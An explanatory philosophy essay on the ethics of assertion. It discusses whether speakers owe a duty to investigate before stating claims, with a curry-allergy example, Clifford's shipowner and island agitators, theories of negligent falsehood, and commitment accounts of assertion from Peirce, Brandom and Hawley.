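# The duty to investigate before speaking, and whether assertion puts one's authority behind a claim

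## What does it mean to assert something, and to investigate first?

The ethics of assertion concerns what people owe one another when they state something as fact. Much of what anyone knows about history, medicine or a friend's whereabouts comes from other people's statements, and listeners have time to check only a few of them. A speaker can therefore do damage without lying, by saying something she believes but has not taken the trouble to check. The philosopher J. L. Austin described this risk in 1946, writing about telling others "I know" that "if I say it lightly, I may be responsible for getting you into trouble." *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) sets out to defend this passage.

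A duty to investigate before speaking would be a duty not to assert a claim until one has looked into it enough. Philosophers of language approach the idea through the rules of assertion, and epistemologists through the trust listeners place in speakers. Moral philosophers ask whether people must find out if their actions are wrong, and courts consider the harm that false statements do. These groups do not always mean the same thing by "investigate" or "assert".

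### The curry

One example illustrates most of the difficulties. A host heats a shop-bought curry from the freezer and serves it to a guest, who asks whether it contains cheese. The host remembers buying it for a vegan dinner and tells him, "There is no cheese in this curry." She believes this, but she has not read the label, though the box is on the counter. A mistake would mean an unpleasant mouthful if the guest merely dislikes cheese, but it could kill him if he has a dangerous dairy allergy.

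The case adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*. In that example, the curry is home-made, the cook remembers preparing it for a vegan dinner over a month ago, and the friend at the table has either a mild dislike of cheese or a deadly allergy. The case is realistic. The Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, warns food businesses that wrong information about allergens could be life-threatening.

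### Asserting, telling and testimony

To assert something is to claim that it is so. A host who says "There is no cheese in this curry" makes an assertion, but she would not if she asked whether there was cheese in it or wished aloud that there were none. The words alone do not determine whether a speaker is asserting something. The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a thought from the act of putting it forward as true, and conditional sentences show why. A host who says "If there is no cheese in this curry, you can eat it" uses the same words but leaves open whether there is any cheese. An actor who speaks the line on stage has not asserted it either. A speaker can also assert something without a full sentence, since pointing at the pot and saying "dairy-free" is usually enough.

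Guessing is closer to assertion. Someone who guesses that the curry has no cheese is right or wrong depending on what is in it, just as the host is, but she has less to answer for. *Speech Act*, an introductory article, holds that "How do you know that?" is a fair challenge to an assertion, and that a speaker who cannot meet it has to take the assertion back. The same challenge is out of place as a response to a guess. Supposing carries even less responsibility. A guest who says "Suppose there is cheese in it; where is the nearest hospital?" has made no mistake if the curry turns out to have no cheese in it.

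In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk describe ordinary assertion as committing to a proposition that one presents in a conversation. Philosophers have argued for decades over what else it involves. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017) lists six main views, one of which is that the word "assertion" picks out no single interesting kind of act. Even someone who holds that view can see that the host flatly told her guest there is no cheese and did not present it as a guess.

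If she had said only "I bought it for a vegan dinner," she would have asserted something about her shopping and left the guest to draw the conclusion about cheese. Paul Grice, who developed the theory of such hints, called what a speaker conveys this way an implicature. An implicature can mislead as badly as an assertion, but here the guest would at least know the host's evidence.

Telling is asserting something to a particular person whom the speaker means to take her word for it. The two can come apart. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill says that the station is closed, thinking that Lisa is still in the room. She has already left. Bill has asserted that the station is closed but has not told Lisa so. Hinchman attaches a difference in standing to the distinction: the person told may, if someone challenges him on the point, hold the speaker to account for a reason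 to believe it, while a person who merely overhears may not. (He doubts that any rule lets every hearer demand reasons from every asserter, though he suspects that the philosopher Robert Brandom believes in one.)

Testimony is what people say, in or out of court, considered as a source of belief and knowledge for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a dispute over whether testifying is simply asserting. For C. A. J. Coady, the speaker must also have the competence or authority to state the matter truly, and must address people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Elizabeth Fricker preferred a definition that restricts neither the subject nor the speaker's standing towards it. Her wider definition better suits the study of careless speech. Under Coady's, a host who told a guest what was in her curry when she had no idea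 would not have testified at all, which would exclude the case most in need of judgment. Jennifer Lackey adds that a listener can reasonably take a remark as testimony whatever the speaker intended, so a second guest who overhears the host and eats the curry is relying on her testimony even though she was not speaking to him.

### What there is to look into

"She should have looked into it" is ambiguous. The obvious reading is that the host should have investigated whether her claim is true, by reading the label on the curry. But she could also investigate her own grounds for the claim. If she asks herself why she thinks there is no cheese, she will remember shopping for a vegan dinner, and she may realise that she bought other curries on the same trip. This takes a few seconds and reveals nothing about what is in the box, but seeing how little she had to go on may be enough to make her read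 the label.

The label may not settle whether it would be wrong for the host to make the statement. She may also have to know who is listening and what he will do with her answer. She could ask the guest whether he just dislikes cheese or is allergic to it, and from his reply she would learn how much depends on her answer. She might even realize that she was about to say the wrong thing, because a curry without cheese can still contain cream or butter. "There is no cheese in this curry" would then be true and well supported, but it could still put an allergic guest in hospital. Some statements are wrong to make for reasons unrelated to evidence. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a speaker gives away a secret. She may know perfectly well that what she says is true, and she would have to recall her promise to realize that she should keep quiet.

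An argument for a duty to investigate can slide from one of these inquiries to another. Suppose that people must find out whether their actions are wrong. Taken literally, this means the host must find out whether she may say what she is about to say. To conclude that she must read the label, we also have to assume that whether she may say it depends on what is in the curry, or on how well she knows what is in it.

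Having good evidence is also different from having looked for it. A host who cooked the curry herself has excellent evidence that it contains no cheese, though she never set out to discover this. Another host might carefully read the ingredients on a box without noticing that it belongs to last week's curry. She has investigated, but her evidence is nearly worthless. Most of the rules that philosophers have proposed for proper assertion, which require knowledge, justified belief or truth, concern the speaker's relation to the claim when she speaks, whereas a duty to investigate concerns what she did beforehand.

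*Do Your Homework!*, a paper on what people owe one another before they form damaging beliefs, treats inquiry as a set of activities: conducting tests, interviewing people and seeking out evidence. Jane Friedman, whose work the book chapter *Inquiry* discusses, takes it to be a state of mind, a questioning attitude towards something. An actor can copy an investigator's movements without inquiring into anything, and a person sitting in an armchair can inquire by putting together evidence she already has.

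A duty to investigate probably needs something from both accounts. The host who runs her eye down the label while thinking about the rice has not investigated, and the host who wonders about cheese without reading the box beside her has done little better. But thinking alone can count as investigating. When the home cook goes back over what she put in the pot, she is checking, and that may be all the checking she needs.

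### Three ways to comply

People assert a great many things in a day, and nobody could research them all. A duty to investigate before speaking does not ask anyone to, because it is conditional. "Find out whether there is cheese in the curry" leaves the host one way of complying. "Do not tell him there is no cheese unless you have looked into it enough" leaves her three: she can check, she can hedge ("I think so, but I haven't read the box"), or she can make no claim about it. Written out for any speaker S and claim p, the requirement is:

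*It ought to be the case that, if S asserts p, then S has looked into p enough.*

It does not follow that S ought to look into p, since S may never assert it. The requirement is also only to have investigated before asserting, so a host who read the label last week and remembers it need not read it again tonight.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), in an article on the ethics of ignorance, finds that a duty to question all one's beliefs seems to be poor advice, and that a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree is not detailed enough to be of any help. A duty to investigate enough before asserting something is far less sweeping than the first, because it applies only when someone is about to make an assertion. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because "enough" is still unspecified, and what is enough for the guest who dislikes cheese may fall well short for the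 guest with the allergy.

Speakers also withdraw different things with different hedges. Hinchman imagines a speaker who has just said that ancient writers discussed the liar paradox earlier than her listener thinks. If she adds "don't take my word for it" and sends him to a book, she is no longer telling him this, but she is still asserting it. If she adds "No, I'm not sure", she takes back the assertion as well. Similarly, the host can say "There's no cheese in it, but don't take my word for it, the box is over there", which leaves the guest to check while she stands by the claim, or she can say "No cheese. Wait, I'm not sure" and withdraw the claim.

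Sometimes she has to say something. A host who sees an allergic guest about to eat can hardly just change the subject. Restaurants are held to a stricter standard, since the Food Standards Agency expects trained staff to be able to talk to customers about allergens and to know where to find the information. A waiter who shrugs when asked fails at his job, or in his duty to keep customers safe, but the duty to investigate before speaking would not by itself forbid the shrug.

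### Wrongdoing, blame and complaint

Suppose the host does read the label, but it is misprinted and the guest falls ill. Whether she acted wrongly is a different question from whether she is to blame, and Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, calls this "the crucial distinction in this area". The standard illustration comes from Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. She has poisoned him, but she may be blameless. The host with the misprinted label looks a lot like Anne. The host who never picked up the box is a harder case, because she could have checked in ten seconds. She might plead ignorance of fact, because she didn't know about the cheese, or moral ignorance, because she didn't know it was wrong to speak without checking. Rosen and Harman disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses anyone.

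A duty to investigate before speaking is almost certainly pro tanto, the philosophers' term for a real duty that other considerations can outweigh. Someone who sees a child heading for a frozen pond should shout "It won't hold you!" whether or not she has tested the ice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise allows that a person who lies to save a life may break a rule of assertion and still do what is permissible, all things considered. But a speaker whose duty to investigate was outweighed can still have a duty to correct herself later. If the ice turns out to be a foot thick, the person who shouted should probably say so.

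If the host owes it to the guest not to speak without checking, he has a grievance when she does. He can also release her from the duty by saying, "Don't get up, I only dislike the stuff." By contrast, dropping litter is wrong, but no particular passer-by can waive the duty not to do it.

*Do Your Homework!* argues that people can owe each other a duty to investigate. It draws on Joseph Raz's theory of rights, in which a person has a right when one of their interests is reason enough to hold others to a duty. In one example, coworkers hear rumours that a colleague once drove drunk. The paper argues that they owe it to the colleague to look further before believing the rumours, or to leave the question open. This duty governs belief, and the person who can complain if it is broken is the one the belief is about. In the curry example, the obvious person to complain is the listener. A dinner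 guest who repeats the rumour as fact without checking it may have to answer to both the colleague and the listener.

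## Whom does a sincere but careless speaker wrong?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford tells two stories about people who sincerely believed something they had no right to believe. In the first part, "The Duty of Inquiry", he concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." The people in one of the stories did their damage by publishing what they believed, though readers usually take the essay to be about private belief.

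### Clifford's two stories

Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old and was never very well built, and people have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. He considers an expensive overhaul but talks himself out of his worries, telling himself that the ship has survived plenty of storms, that Providence will protect these families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect builders and contractors. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths because he reached his belief "by stifling his doubts" rather than by patient investigation.

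The other story is set on an island where some inhabitants hold a religion that teaches neither original sin nor eternal punishment. A suspicion spreads that its followers use unfair means to teach children their doctrines, and even that they steal children and hide them from their families. A group of men form a society to agitate about this, publish grave accusations against individual citizens of high standing, and do all they can to damage their careers. The outcry leads to a Commission, which finds the accused innocent. The agitators could easily have found the evidence of this with a fair inquiry. Although the agitators sincerely believed the charges, their neighbours no longer regard them as honourable.

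Clifford concludes from both stories that these people had no right to believe what they did on the evidence they had. This omits the important fact that the agitators harmed people by making statements. If they had formed the same conviction on the same gossip and kept it to themselves, no citizen would have had his name in a pamphlet or his livelihood under attack. Clifford's complaint that they could easily have learned the truth first applies to the statements at least as well as to the beliefs.

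Clifford then changes the endings. The ship turns out to be sound and makes many more voyages, and a more accurate investigation shows that the accused islanders were guilty. Clifford thinks neither change makes the shipowner or the agitators less guilty. The agitators "would not be innocent, they would only be not found out." He argues that an action is right or wrong when someone does it, and that nothing that happens later can change that.

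We can test this by imagining societies on two islands. Both hear the same rumours, make no inquiries and print the same pamphlet, but the accused are innocent on one island and guilty on the other. The two societies were equally careless, since they did the same things on the same evidence. Clifford seems right about this much. But they have different things to answer for. One has ruined innocent people and owes them a retraction and whatever it can do to restore their careers, while the other has exposed kidnappers. In the same way, a shipowner whose leaky ship happens to reach port has risked the passengers' lives, but he has no deaths to answer for. Philosophers discuss this as moral luck. "Guilt" can mean how badly someone behaved or how much he has to answer for, and Clifford's claim is much more convincing on the first meaning.

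### Lying, bullshit, recklessness and negligence

Suppose four members of the society sign the false pamphlet about the stolen children. The first has seen the children safe at home with their parents. The second doesn't know whether anyone took them and doesn't care, because he is running for office and the story is popular. The third believes the story but realises it could be wrong. She knows the school registers would settle the matter, but she signs without checking them. The fourth heard the story from friends, and it has never occurred to her that it might be untrue.

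The man who has seen the children is lying. On the traditional definition, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying* gives it, a liar asserts something he believes to be false and intends to deceive his listener about it. (Most recent definitions drop the intention to deceive, because of cases like that of a student who tells a dean "I did not cheat in the exam" when both know that the dean has proof.)

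The candidate for office is bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. *The Wrong of Bullshit* (Harris 2023) finds Frankfurt's most developed account in a 2006 book. On that account, a bullshitter doesn't care whether his assertions are true, and he hides this indifference in order to manipulate people. A liar misrepresents the facts, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents himself as someone who cares about them. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lying, because a liar at least has to keep track of what is true.

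The woman who ignored the registers is reckless, as criminal lawyers generally use the word, because she saw a risk of being wrong and took it. The woman who relied on her friends is negligent. She saw no risk, but a reasonable person about to accuse her neighbours of kidnapping would have seen one.

These categories describe a person at a given moment, and people can move between them. Clifford's shipowner is aware of the danger at first, but he "knowingly and willingly" works himself into believing that the ship is safe. On the day it sails he no longer sees the risk, which makes him look merely negligent. Clifford treats him as worse than that because of how he came to his belief. The agitators are harder to place, because listening to "the voice of prejudice and passion" might describe people who suppressed their doubts or people who never had any.

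Harris argues that bullshit is wrong when it is negligent, and that it includes unintentional indifference to the truth. He doubts that bullshit in Frankfurt's sense is always wrong, and imagines a father who has no idea whether there is an afterlife but describes one to comfort his daughter when her dog dies. He also thinks Frankfurt's definition leaves out the worst offenders. Frankfurt thinks habitual bullshitters lose track of what is true, but if they do, they can no longer be aware of their own indifference and hide it, as his definition requires. Harris compares the careless speaker to a roofing contractor who throws building material into a busy street without checking for pedestrians. She may be lazy, inexperienced or malicious, but she is negligent in each case because she did not look.

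This account explains well why sincerity is not enough, but it is a weaker description of the woman who relied on her friends, because she is not indifferent to the truth. She signed the pamphlet because she was horrified at the thought that someone was stealing children. A person can care a great deal whether something is true and still fail to check it, sometimes because caring so much makes her quick to believe. *Epistemic Insouciance* (Cassam, 2018) describes a casual lack of concern about whether one's beliefs have any basis in reality, a vice that fits other careless speakers better.

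The negligent woman's claim is what Jennifer Saul calls a negligent falsehood. Saul (2021) defines this in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, slides for a talk on misleading statistics, as a false claim made "without sufficient care to ascertain its truth value". Her example is Fred, a public health official who announces at a press conference that COVID-19 rates are going down. He remembers someone telling him this but hasn't checked it, and it is false. Saul adds that a bartender who said the same thing while chatting with a friend might not be negligent. She takes a similar view of the pandemic claim that masks cut oxygen by up to 60%. A politician, journalist or medical professional who passed it on in good faith was negligent, but perhaps an ordinary member of the public was not.

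Saul's definition requires the claim to be false, so Clifford's agitators would not have uttered a negligent falsehood if the accused had turned out to be guilty. They would have been just as negligent, but their lucky guess would not have spread a falsehood, and Saul is classifying the ways in which falsehoods spread. She therefore need not be disagreeing with Clifford.

Saul had introduced the idea in a 2018 chapter, *Negligent Falsehood, White Ignorance, and False News*, which is mainly about true statements. News stories about crimes by black men may each be accurate, but if broadcasters select them disproportionately, the stories together convey a damaging falsehood. Fred could do something similar on his own. If he truthfully says that confirmed cases are falling but doesn't think to mention a shortage of tests, people will conclude that the disease is spreading less. A duty to check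 each claim before making it would not prevent either case. The broadcaster may have checked every story, but it failed to look into the impression its selection would give.

Fred and Bob have different jobs, and some accounts of negligence treat that difference as important. In Cardiff University's *Poisonous Words* (2018), the linguist Chris Heffer calls a speaker "epistemically negligent" if she has a duty of care about the facts and, in proportion to that duty, neither investigates enough nor hedges enough. He imagines a president who sees only unreliable news and sincerely believes all of it. The president is not lying or bullshitting, but Heffer does not excuse him as merely "mistaken", because a president has a strong duty to find out. In later work, Heffer holds that ordinary readers who repeat false news have no specific duty of this kind and so are not negligent.

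Harris objects with a case similar to the curry one. He is serving food at a departmental potluck when someone asks whether a dish contains peanut oil. Taking the question for small talk, he says "no" without knowing or caring, and the person ends up in hospital. He had no special role at the potluck, but he is surely to blame. Harris therefore prefers Saul's 2018 account, which, as he describes it, also considers the likely consequences of speaking and the speaker's ability to avoid harming others. On that account, Bob's duty does not depend only on his job. If the friend at the bar is trying to decide whether it is safe to visit his frail mother, Bob should say where he heard about the falling rates.

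### The person spoken about

A listener who relies on a careless statement has an obvious complaint. The islanders whom the agitators accused have a different one, because they did not rely on the accusations and may not have heard them until their customers stopped coming.

*Do Your Homework!* gives the colleague in its drunk-driving example a right that would support such a complaint, the "degree of inquiry right". Applying Raz's theory of rights, the paper argues that if his reputation or his relationship with another person depends on what she believes about him, and his interest in that belief is important enough to place her under a duty, she owes him a certain amount of inquiry before she makes up her mind.

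How much inquiry she owes him depends on what he stands to lose. The paper's working answer is that she should be able to meet the "most demanding reasonable objections" he could raise. A rumour that a colleague has bought a dog normally requires no inquiry, but the rumour about drunk driving requires a good deal. The coworkers can believe that rumour straight away, however, if it comes with a video of the colleague at the wheel saying he is too drunk to drive. The right can also give way to more important duties. An exhausted cancer surgeon who overhears gossip about a new resident's love life does not have to investigate it when his patients need his time.

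The paper holds that someone can violate the right by believing something true. Mark, a recovering alcoholic, comes home from a reception smelling of wine that another guest spilled on him, and his partner Maria concludes that he has been drinking. According to the paper, she wrongs him by deciding too quickly, and would have wronged him even if he had been drinking. On this view, the guilty islanders in Clifford's second ending could complain that nobody had taken the trouble to find out whether they were guilty. The complaint is weak because they are kidnappers, but people accused of crimes do seem to be entitled to more than a guess that happens to be correct.

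All of this concerns forming beliefs and does not automatically apply to speech. Suppose a coworker hears the rumour and keeps an open mind about it, as the degree-of-inquiry right requires. He then tells the whole department, as a fact, that the colleague was caught driving drunk, because it makes a good story. He has formed no hasty belief, so he has not violated the right. But the colleague is much worse off than if the coworker had believed the rumour and said nothing.

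To cover this case, the argument needs a premise about what people tell each other. The colleague has an interest in what others say about him as well as in what they think, because people tend to believe what they hear. The paper comes close to such a premise when it cites libel laws as evidence that reputation can give rise to duties. But the wrong it describes there is spreading false information to ruin someone's reputation, and a sincere but careless speaker doesn't intend to do that.

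On Raz's theory, an interest creates a right only if it justifies the burden on other people, which is easier to argue for speech than for belief. Maria may be unable to help thinking that Mark has been drinking. The paper's reply has to be that she should then reopen the question, which is asking quite a lot of her. But she can easily avoid telling their friends. The tired surgeon can also keep what he overheard to himself, which respects the resident's reputation without harming his patients.

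The coworker cannot easily blame the listeners for the damage to the colleague's reputation, even if everyone at lunch owed the colleague some inquiry before believing the story. He stated it as a fact, which gave them the impression that someone had already checked. He would have a better excuse if he had told them it was only a rumour. The number of listeners also matters. Evidence that is good enough for a person to make up her own mind may not be good enough for her to tell the department, since much more of the colleague's reputation then depends on her being right.

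With these additions, a person would have a right that nobody assert something damaging about him without having investigated enough to answer his reasonable objections. The agitators violated this right, because they could not have answered the first objection any of the accused would have made.

Oderberg, in *The Morality of Reputation and the Judgment of Others*, would protect people's reputations even more strongly. He defines reputation as the general consensus of judgment about a person's character. He argues that a good reputation is akin to a property right and that nobody should damage it without a serious reason based on justice or the common welfare. He thinks it is better for a bad person to have a good reputation than the bad one he deserves, mainly because people tend to live up or down to what others expect of them. For Oderberg, rash judgment (the traditional name for thinking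 badly of someone without warrant) therefore includes thinking badly of someone on sufficient evidence, in all but a fairly narrow range of cases. He likewise counts saying bad things that are true as defamation in the moral sense, though the law usually does not.

If Oderberg is right, investigating a claim often doesn't make it permissible to repeat it. A coworker who confirmed the drunk driving in court records would still need a good reason to tell anyone. A duty like this seems plausible, since most people would think badly of someone who dug up a colleague's old conviction and read it out at lunch, however accurate it was. But this is a duty of discretion, and a speaker can't fulfill it by checking the records. A speaker can also have a good reason to speak and still need to investigate. The agitators had a serious reason to speak if children really were disappearing, and this made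 it more important for them to find out whether it was true.

*Do Your Homework!* denies that charity explains what is wrong with hasty judgments. It objects that a general duty of charity would demand too much, and that charity concerns how one treats people more than what one believes about them. The second objection is much weaker when applied to speech, because telling others about someone's faults is a way of treating that person.

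### The public

Clifford thought that the agitators wronged mankind, as does everyone else who believes things carelessly. He argued that people inherit their words and ways of thinking from earlier generations and pass them on to later ones, so "no one man's belief is in any case a private matter". Even a villager's few slow sentences in the alehouse may help to keep a superstition alive or kill it off.

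Clifford also says that a man's carelessness about what he believes spreads to his friends. They learn that he doesn't much mind whether things are true, and they become careless about the truth of what they tell him. Clifford compares this to theft. A theft of money may do little harm to the person robbed, but a society that becomes "a den of thieves" can't survive, and neither can one whose members have lost the habit of testing what they hear.

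He offers no evidence for this, and he applies it to every belief, however trivial. But a man who privately suspects, for no good reason, that his neighbour dyes his hair does not seem to be corrupting anybody. The argument is more convincing when applied to speech, because people can only pick up a habit they can observe. If a newspaper often prints things it has not checked, its readers may stop believing it, or may come to think that nobody checks anything.

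Harris thinks that most of the bullshit in circulation comes from gullible people who pass it on in good faith. In his view, deceivers use up the trust they depend on, which limits how many of them a community can support. A sincere person has nothing to hide, so she gives listeners no warning signs, and she is often a friend or relative whom they already trust. Harris gives no figures for this, but if he is right, sincerity makes a careless speaker more dangerous to the public because it makes her more believable.

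It is less clear that the public can be wronged as a particular person can. Each member's share of the damage is usually tiny, and no one member could give the speaker permission to be careless. But sometimes most of the harm falls on particular people. The crime coverage discussed in Saul's chapter misinforms everyone who watches it, and black men then have to live among viewers who are afraid of them. *Do Your Homework!* counts the well-being of a person's social group among the interests that can ground that person's right, so on its view a black man might have a complaint about the coverage even if it never mentioned him.

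Saul also thinks experts owe the public more than care before they speak. In 2006 the political scientist Walter Mebane wrote that a test based on Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in certain sets of numbers, was worth taking seriously as a way to detect election fraud. After the 2020 US election, people applied the law to the first digits of precinct vote counts, where it does not work, and concluded that Joe Biden's totals were fraudulent. Although Mebane had not been careless, he quickly wrote a new paper explaining that those digits provide no evidence about possible fraud. Saul cites this as a case where it was important to intervene.

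### Honest mistakes

Someone might reply that the agitators made an honest mistake, and that an honest mistake wrongs nobody. Clifford gives this some support in the second part of his essay, where he writes that when a man says something untrue without knowing it, "it is only his knowledge or his judgment which is in fault", whereas a liar's moral character is to blame.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because calling the agitators' mistake "honest" means only that they were sincere, which nobody disputes. The philosopher Bernard Williams counted both sincerity and accuracy among the virtues of truth, as Hazlett notes in *Truthfulness without Truth*, and a person can have one without the other. If someone reads the school registers carefully but the clerk has copied them out wrongly, she has made an honest mistake despite taking care, and it would be harsh to call her anything worse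 than unlucky. The agitators were careless because they did not bother to ask, and the people they ruined would hardly feel better on learning that the agitators had meant well.

A better version of the objection is that the woman who relied on her friends did not notice she was taking a risk, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they did not notice. Legal theorists have long argued about this. Fletcher (2002) defends blaming people for harm they cause through inadvertent negligence. Trofimov (2022), in *Negligence is not Ignorance*, describes a newer challenge to the idea that people are directly responsible for negligent conduct, which comes from work on what a person must know to be responsible.

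Even if that challenge succeeded, it would show only that the woman is not to blame. She might still have wronged the people she accused, and they could still reasonably expect her to take the pamphlet back and apologise. The challenge also has little bearing on the woman who thought of checking the registers and decided not to, or on the shipowner, who had plenty of doubts before he got rid of them.

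It can be difficult to distinguish negligence from mere error. Shiffrin, in *Learning from Lawyers about Deception*, suggests that the distinction depends on how people in different relationships rely on one another for information, and on when that reliance makes them responsible. This would explain why Fred bears more responsibility than Bob, and why the same remark can be harmless in a bar and negligent at a press conference. It would also mean that nobody can tell from the speaker's evidence alone whether a mistake was negligent.

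The other objection is that the agitators' real fault was their belief. Once they were convinced that children were in danger, speaking out was natural and perhaps even their duty. Clifford's reply to the opposite suggestion, that only the action was wrong, helps to answer this objection. He grants that a man whose belief is so fixed that he cannot think otherwise "still has a choice in the action suggested by it", and so cannot use the strength of his convictions to escape the duty of investigating. So an agitator who could not give up his suspicions could still have asked a few questions before going to the printer.

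Clifford adds that the action is only part of the fault, because someone who already believes a thing cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt. He is probably right that convinced people investigate poorly. This is a good reason to look into an accusation early, or to have someone less committed do it, but it does not make publishing the accusation any less of a wrong.

A speaker can also be careless without having a faulty belief. The coworker who told the story at lunch had formed no belief about it. Or suppose a more diligent agitator had spent months gathering evidence and correctly identified a kidnapper, but then gave the printer the name of the kidnapper's innocent cousin. Her belief would be true and well supported, but the cousin would still have a complaint against her because she did not read the proofs.

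## Does asserting a claim put the speaker's authority behind it?

The philosopher Peter Pagin writes that someone who asserts a claim "puts her authority behind the proposition, so to speak" (quoted in Boyd 2016, *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility*). This could mean several things. When the host tells her guest that there is no cheese in the curry, she may be presenting herself as well placed to know. She may be accepting that he can blame her if she is wrong. She may also be licensing him to repeat the claim to others and refer them to her if they question it.

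People can stake something on a claim, present themselves as knowing it, or let others refer questions about it back to them, and they can do one of these without the others. A man who bets on a horse will lose money if another horse wins, but he does not present himself as knowing the result. A colleague who whispers "There are redundancies coming, but you didn't hear it from me" presents herself as knowing, but refuses to let anyone refer questions back to her.

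### Liability for being wrong

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce studied assertion through its most solemn form, the sworn affidavit. A man who swears an affidavit before a notary arranges to suffer if what he swears is untrue. Peirce thought that every assertion does this on a smaller scale, with "a forfeit no smaller for being unnamed". The speaker usually risks her reputation for truthfulness. Peirce thought this also explained why anyone believes her, since listeners would have no reason to do so if she risked nothing by lying. For example, nobody is punished for saying "I am perfectly delighted to see you" when it is untrue, and nobody takes much notice of the remark.

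William Alston's more exact version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a speaker takes responsibility for a claim if she knowingly opens herself to blame should it be false. Her liability depends on what others may do to her, not on how she feels. This helps with a difficult case in an older supplement to the encyclopedia, about a thirteen-year-old psychopath who boasted of looking people in the eye and lying to them. He may have felt no commitment to anything he said, but his mother was still entitled to blame him for his lies.

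Liability does not distinguish assertions from bets, since both carry it. Peirce saw this and located the difference in what the speaker wants from the other person. Someone who offers a bet hopes the other person will take responsibility for the opposite claim, whereas someone who makes an assertion wants the listener to accept the claim. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, adds that even a guess can carry liability in some circumstances.

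Liability also does not clearly oblige a speaker to give reasons. Shapiro imagines a detective who declares, "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty." If someone produces what looks like a proof of Smith's innocence, the detective has to find something wrong with it or eat his hat. But if someone merely asks for the evidence against Smith, the detective can reply "Just wait and you'll see" without going back on what he said.

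Peirce did expect some speakers to have done their research. He had contempt for men who call a thing impossible before seriously studying how to do it. A man who calls something inconceivable, he wrote, should give a full account of his attempts to conceive it, and otherwise "he may be set down as a trifler." Boyd cites this as an example of a mild penalty for saying something false. But in the passage, the man gets this reputation for failing to show that he tried, and he would get it even if the thing really were inconceivable. Peirce seems to rely here on a demand for inquiry that is missing from his account of liability.

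### The comparison with promising

Watson (2004), in *Asserting and Promising*, distinguishes two layers of commitment. Someone who promises to ring the repair shop at eight is mainly committed to doing so. A host who says there is no cheese in a curry cannot make that true by saying it, so her main commitment has to be to something that does not depend on what she does next. Watson takes this to be that her claim is defensible. Promising and asserting also bring a secondary commitment to respond in certain ways if someone asks questions or things go wrong. For the host, this means defending what she said.

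According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katherine Hawley holds that anyone who makes an assertion on some question also promises to speak truthfully about it. On this view, the speaker keeps or breaks the promise at the same moment she makes it.

This timing matters for careless speakers. Someone who has promised to ring the repair shop can set an alarm afterwards. The host can do nothing afterwards to make her statement true, so she has to take any care over keeping her promise before she speaks. Hawley's view therefore offers a quick argument for investigating first: people should take reasonable care to keep their promises, an assertion includes a promise to speak truthfully, and speakers can take care over that promise only beforehand.

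The argument depends on what "truthfully" means. If it means "sincerely", the careless host has kept her promise, because she believed what she said. She has broken it only if she promised that what she said would be true, and that is a lot to read into an ordinary remark.

An objection in the encyclopedia is that people can soften assertions but not promises. Someone can say "Maybe I will do it," but "I promise that maybe I will do it" is not a promise. Hawley might be able to reply that a person who says "maybe" could be promising to speak truthfully about what is possible. It is harder to believe that a speaker promises something to every listener. A man who tells everyone in a railway carriage that it is going to be a hot summer does not seem to have promised each passenger anything, and they have had no chance to refuse.

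Pruss (2010) also treats asserting as a kind of promising. He holds that someone who breaks a promise while believing she is keeping it is culpable if her belief was unjustified, but not if it was justified. He also mentions a person who keeps a promise without knowing that she is doing so. In the curry example, the host who never picked up the box is to blame for her false statement, while the host who read a misprinted label is not. A third host, who never looked but happened to be right, kept her promise by luck.

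### Answering challenges and licensing others

Robert Brandom describes assertion as a move in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who asserts a claim takes on a responsibility to justify it and gives others the authority to assert it too. As Shapiro puts it, the speaker must respond to any appropriate challenge by giving grounds for her claim, disposing of the challenge, or taking the claim back. A listener who repeats the claim can meet a challenge by replying that the speaker said so.

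In John MacFarlane's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the speaker commits herself to answering any appropriate challenge by giving adequate grounds or, where appropriate, by deferring to someone whose word she is relying on. She can escape this commitment only by withdrawing the assertion.

Suppose the guest passes a plate to his sister and says, "There's no cheese in it." She asks how he knows, and he answers that the host told him. She gives some to her son, who asks the same question and gets a similar answer. Three people have now asserted that there is no cheese in the curry. The guest and his sister each had a respectable reply to "How do you know?", but both were relying on the host, who has not read the label. In Shapiro's version, a speaker's lack of entitlement defeats the licence, so "she told me" was never a good answer, though neither the guest nor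 his sister could have known that.

The licence also goes to anyone who learns of the assertion, even if the speaker wasn't addressing them. This is broader than Hinchman's view, on which the person told has a standing that someone who overhears lacks. Shapiro would restrict the licence for matters of taste, where someone who says that sea cucumbers are tasty licenses only people who like the same sort of food. The claim that the curry contains cheese needs no such restriction, because its truth doesn't depend on who is eating.

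Philosophers disagree about what counts as a challenge to a claim. For Brandom, a challenger has to assert something incompatible with the claim and have an equal initial entitlement to it. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, finds this too restrictive and counts questions such as "How do you know?" and "Is that true?" as challenges. For example, a dinner guest who has no idea what is in the curry lacks the entitlement to contradict the host's claim about its ingredients. On Brandom's view, he could therefore never call on her to justify that claim, even though his ignorance gives him a particular need for a justification.

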